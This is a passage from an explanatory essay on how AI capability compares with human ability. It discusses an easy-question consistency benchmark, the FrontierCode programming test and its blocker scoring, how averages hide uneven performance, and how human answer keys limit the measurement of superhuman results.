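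We can use these dates for a loose test of Yudkowsky's picture. Suppose that GPT-2, from 2019, was roughly at the level of a chimpanzee, and that GPT-4, from 2023, was somewhat above the least able people. If the rest of the human range is tiny compared with that gap, an AI Einstein should have arrived within about a year. In a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 was staying near the human level for longer than he had pictured. In mathematics, getting from GPT-4 to the Riemann hypothesis took three years and eight months, almost as long as the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. But the chimpanzee comparison is very rough, since GPT-2 could write paragraphs and had none of a chimpanzee's physical abilities.

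Progress may also appear to slow near the top of the human range because a system's weaknesses matter more there. Chess programs could spot short tactical tricks better than strong players long before they could beat the best players, who exploited the programs' poor long-term planning. Suppose a task requires getting two parts right, and a program gets one right 99% of the time and the other 50% of the time. Perfecting the stronger part raises its overall success only from 49.5% to 50%, even if the program becomes much better than any person at that part.

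Chess programs of the same general kind as those of the 1990s went on to beat everyone, although many strong players had concluded in that decade that better tactics would never make up for poor strategy. A long period of performance within the human range is therefore weak evidence that a system will remain there.

### Easy questions

Kelly and colleagues wanted to measure how often current models fail at things most people find easy. They wrote questions that needed no special knowledge and would make a model look absurd if it got them wrong. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong in at least one of four attempts.

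Four people then tried each question with pen and paper, without a calculator or the internet, and the researchers kept it only if at least three succeeded. After further checks, 136 questions remained. Each had three variants that changed details such as names or layout but needed the same reasoning, for a total of 544 questions in 136 groups of four.

The researchers gave each of 18 models every question six times. On single tries, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. To measure consistency, the researchers used the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 tries in total. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each of them got at least one correct answer in every group, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether.

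Small differences on single tries can become large ones when every answer has to be right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on consistency. The size of a model's drop depends on how its mistakes are spread across questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its mistakes had been spread at random, it would have got 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. It actually did so 92.4% of the time, because most of its mistakes were on a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong.

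The five best models did better on single tries than the people. People answered the 136 original questions correctly 90.8% of the time, but this overstates their accuracy because the researchers had dropped every question that more than one of the four people got wrong. On all 315 original candidate questions, people were right 80.3% of the time. The reviewer attributed nearly all their errors to slips, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence.

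The models' 86% falls short of perfect consistency, but people may fall short of it too. Kelly and colleagues didn't measure people's consistency, so we can't compare the models with a human score. People's accuracy of 90.8% is compatible with a wide range of consistency scores. If their errors were random, they would get 16 answers in a row right about 21% of the time. If each person always failed on the same groups of questions and never on others, the figure would be about 91%.

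People and models differ more clearly in what they do well than in their overall scores. People scored highest on questions about pictures (84%) and lowest on mathematics and following procedures (76%), while the models scored highest on mathematics and procedures (98%) and lowest on pictures (83%). The percentages come from different sets of questions, so only the order is comparable. The reversed order fits the natural selection argument, since seeing mattered far more to our ancestors' survival than arithmetic did.

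About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, most often misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, or miscounting objects. A language model classified the errors, and a second model's classification gave 72%. Extra reasoning did little to help, since a model that misreads an image at the start can carry the error through the rest of its reasoning. When the researchers set Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to reason less, its consistency fell by 42 points on mathematics and procedures but by only 3 on pictures.

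Other mistakes came from prior knowledge. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after the researchers had changed a crucial detail. People can make this mistake too. When the researchers asked about a treaty that never existed, three of the four people named a real one.

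At least one model had already gotten each question wrong, so the set is not a fair sample of easy tasks. It shows that gaps exist, but models presumably fail less often on the easy questions people ask in everyday use. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished collecting the questions, so newer models still fail some of the questions that older ones failed.

The same model can be at both extremes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model, released under two names with different safeguards. In testing, it solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer can check. But Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% for consistency on Kelly and colleagues' easy questions, and counting its refusals and cut-off answers as correct would raise this only to 76.9%.

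### Professional programming

Professional work is harder to score than mathematics or counting mugs, because clients and colleagues leave much unsaid. A programmer who fixes a fault in one part of a program should look for the same fault elsewhere, even if nobody mentions it. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is meant to test this judgement. Cognition, which sells an AI programmer called Devin, had more than 20 experienced developers write tasks based on the open-source projects they maintain. Each task took its author over 40 hours to prepare.

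The test measures whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring method, which the second version largely keeps. Each task has a list of criteria, some of which are "blockers", meaning a maintainer would reject any work that failed them. A model that fails a blocker gets zero for the task. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

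Code that works can still get zero. One task in the first version was to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output was identical, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution got zero.

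In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Each task scores zero if the model fails any blocker, and otherwise scores the share of weighted criteria met, so the overall score isn't the percentage of tasks completed. For example, a model that cleared every blocker on 60 of 100 tasks and met 80% of the weighted criteria on those would score 48%.

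The result also doesn't show that Fable is half as good as a professional, because the published comparison includes only models, and Lu and colleagues gave no human score for the first version either. A skilled programmer new to a project might also miss one of its unwritten rules and get zero. In real projects, contributors can usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it, whereas in the test the model's work is graded as submitted.

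Many of the tasks were based on code changes that people had already accepted, but Cognition found subtle faults in some of these changes when it checked them. In 80% of tasks, the reference solution now differs from the human one. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in the human version. A different solution doesn't necessarily mean that the original would have failed, but the standard is evidently stricter than ordinary practice. The score is good evidence that the best models still often produce work that a careful maintainer would reject. It doesn't show whether professionals do so less often, and finding that out would require testing them on the same tasks under the same conditions.

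At its "High" setting, Fable cost an average of $6.72 per task, which would pay a professional for a few minutes. At that price, a company might accept a fairly high rate of rejected work, as long as reviewing it doesn't take too long. At the highest setting, the average cost rose to $44.70, but the score was lower than at the setting below it, according to Franzen.

### What an average hides

Suppose one system is right 80% of the time on each of ten tasks, while another is perfect on eight and always fails on the other two. Both average 80%. The uneven system can take over eight of the tasks completely, but it will never finish a job that requires all ten. The even system can do any of the tasks, but someone has to check its work. It would complete all ten correctly only about 11% of the time.

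An average score hides a system's best performance because most tests have a maximum score. A system that can only just solve every Olympiad problem gets the same 100% as one that could also prove the Riemann hypothesis. The average also hides a system's worst performance, because a few persistent failures barely change it. Whether the best or worst performance matters more depends on whether anyone can check the results. One success in many attempts is enough if a proof checker can identify it, but a model that reads the doses on medicine labels has to be right every time.

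People's abilities are uneven too. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) points out that no single brain can match the best human at every task. If "human level" means matching the best person at everything, no human reaches it, and a machine could be more capable than any individual and still fall short. But employers know roughly what a surgeon or a violinist can do and can hire each for the right work, whereas it's harder to guess that a system able to do physics research might miscount mugs.

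### When the answer key is the limit

Some tests can't detect performance above the human level because they use human labels as the correct answers. Suppose an expert labels 1,000 medical scans and gets 50 of them wrong. A system that reads every scan correctly scores 95%, because it disagrees with the expert on those 50, while a system that copies the expert's mistakes scores 100%. Cunningham gives this reliance on human labels as one reason he found so little evidence of superhuman performance in 2023, even though his theory allowed it.

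Mistakes like these occur even in tests for experts. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very difficult questions that specialists wrote to challenge AI. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. A physicist who answered all 99 correctly would have scored 84%. The review covered only questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may be lower in the rest of the exam.

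Easy questions have the same problem. Kelly and colleagues later removed 115 of the 251 groups of questions that had passed their test with people, because of ambiguous wording, errors in the answer key or faulty variants. They also used a model to review the remaining failures, and it classified only about 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly defensible. Reviewing disagreements this way can reveal where a model is right and the key is wrong, but only if the reviewer can tell. When the work is too hard for any reviewer to judge, the evaluation problem returns.

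An answer key also limits which questions a test can include, because the author has to know the answer, or believe they do. An exam couldn't ask for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and supply a model answer, for example, because nobody has proved it. To measure performance above the human level, a test needs another way to judge results, such as a proof checker, the outcome of a future event or a game against an opponent. AlphaGo Zero showed its strength by winning games rather than by matching professionals' moves.
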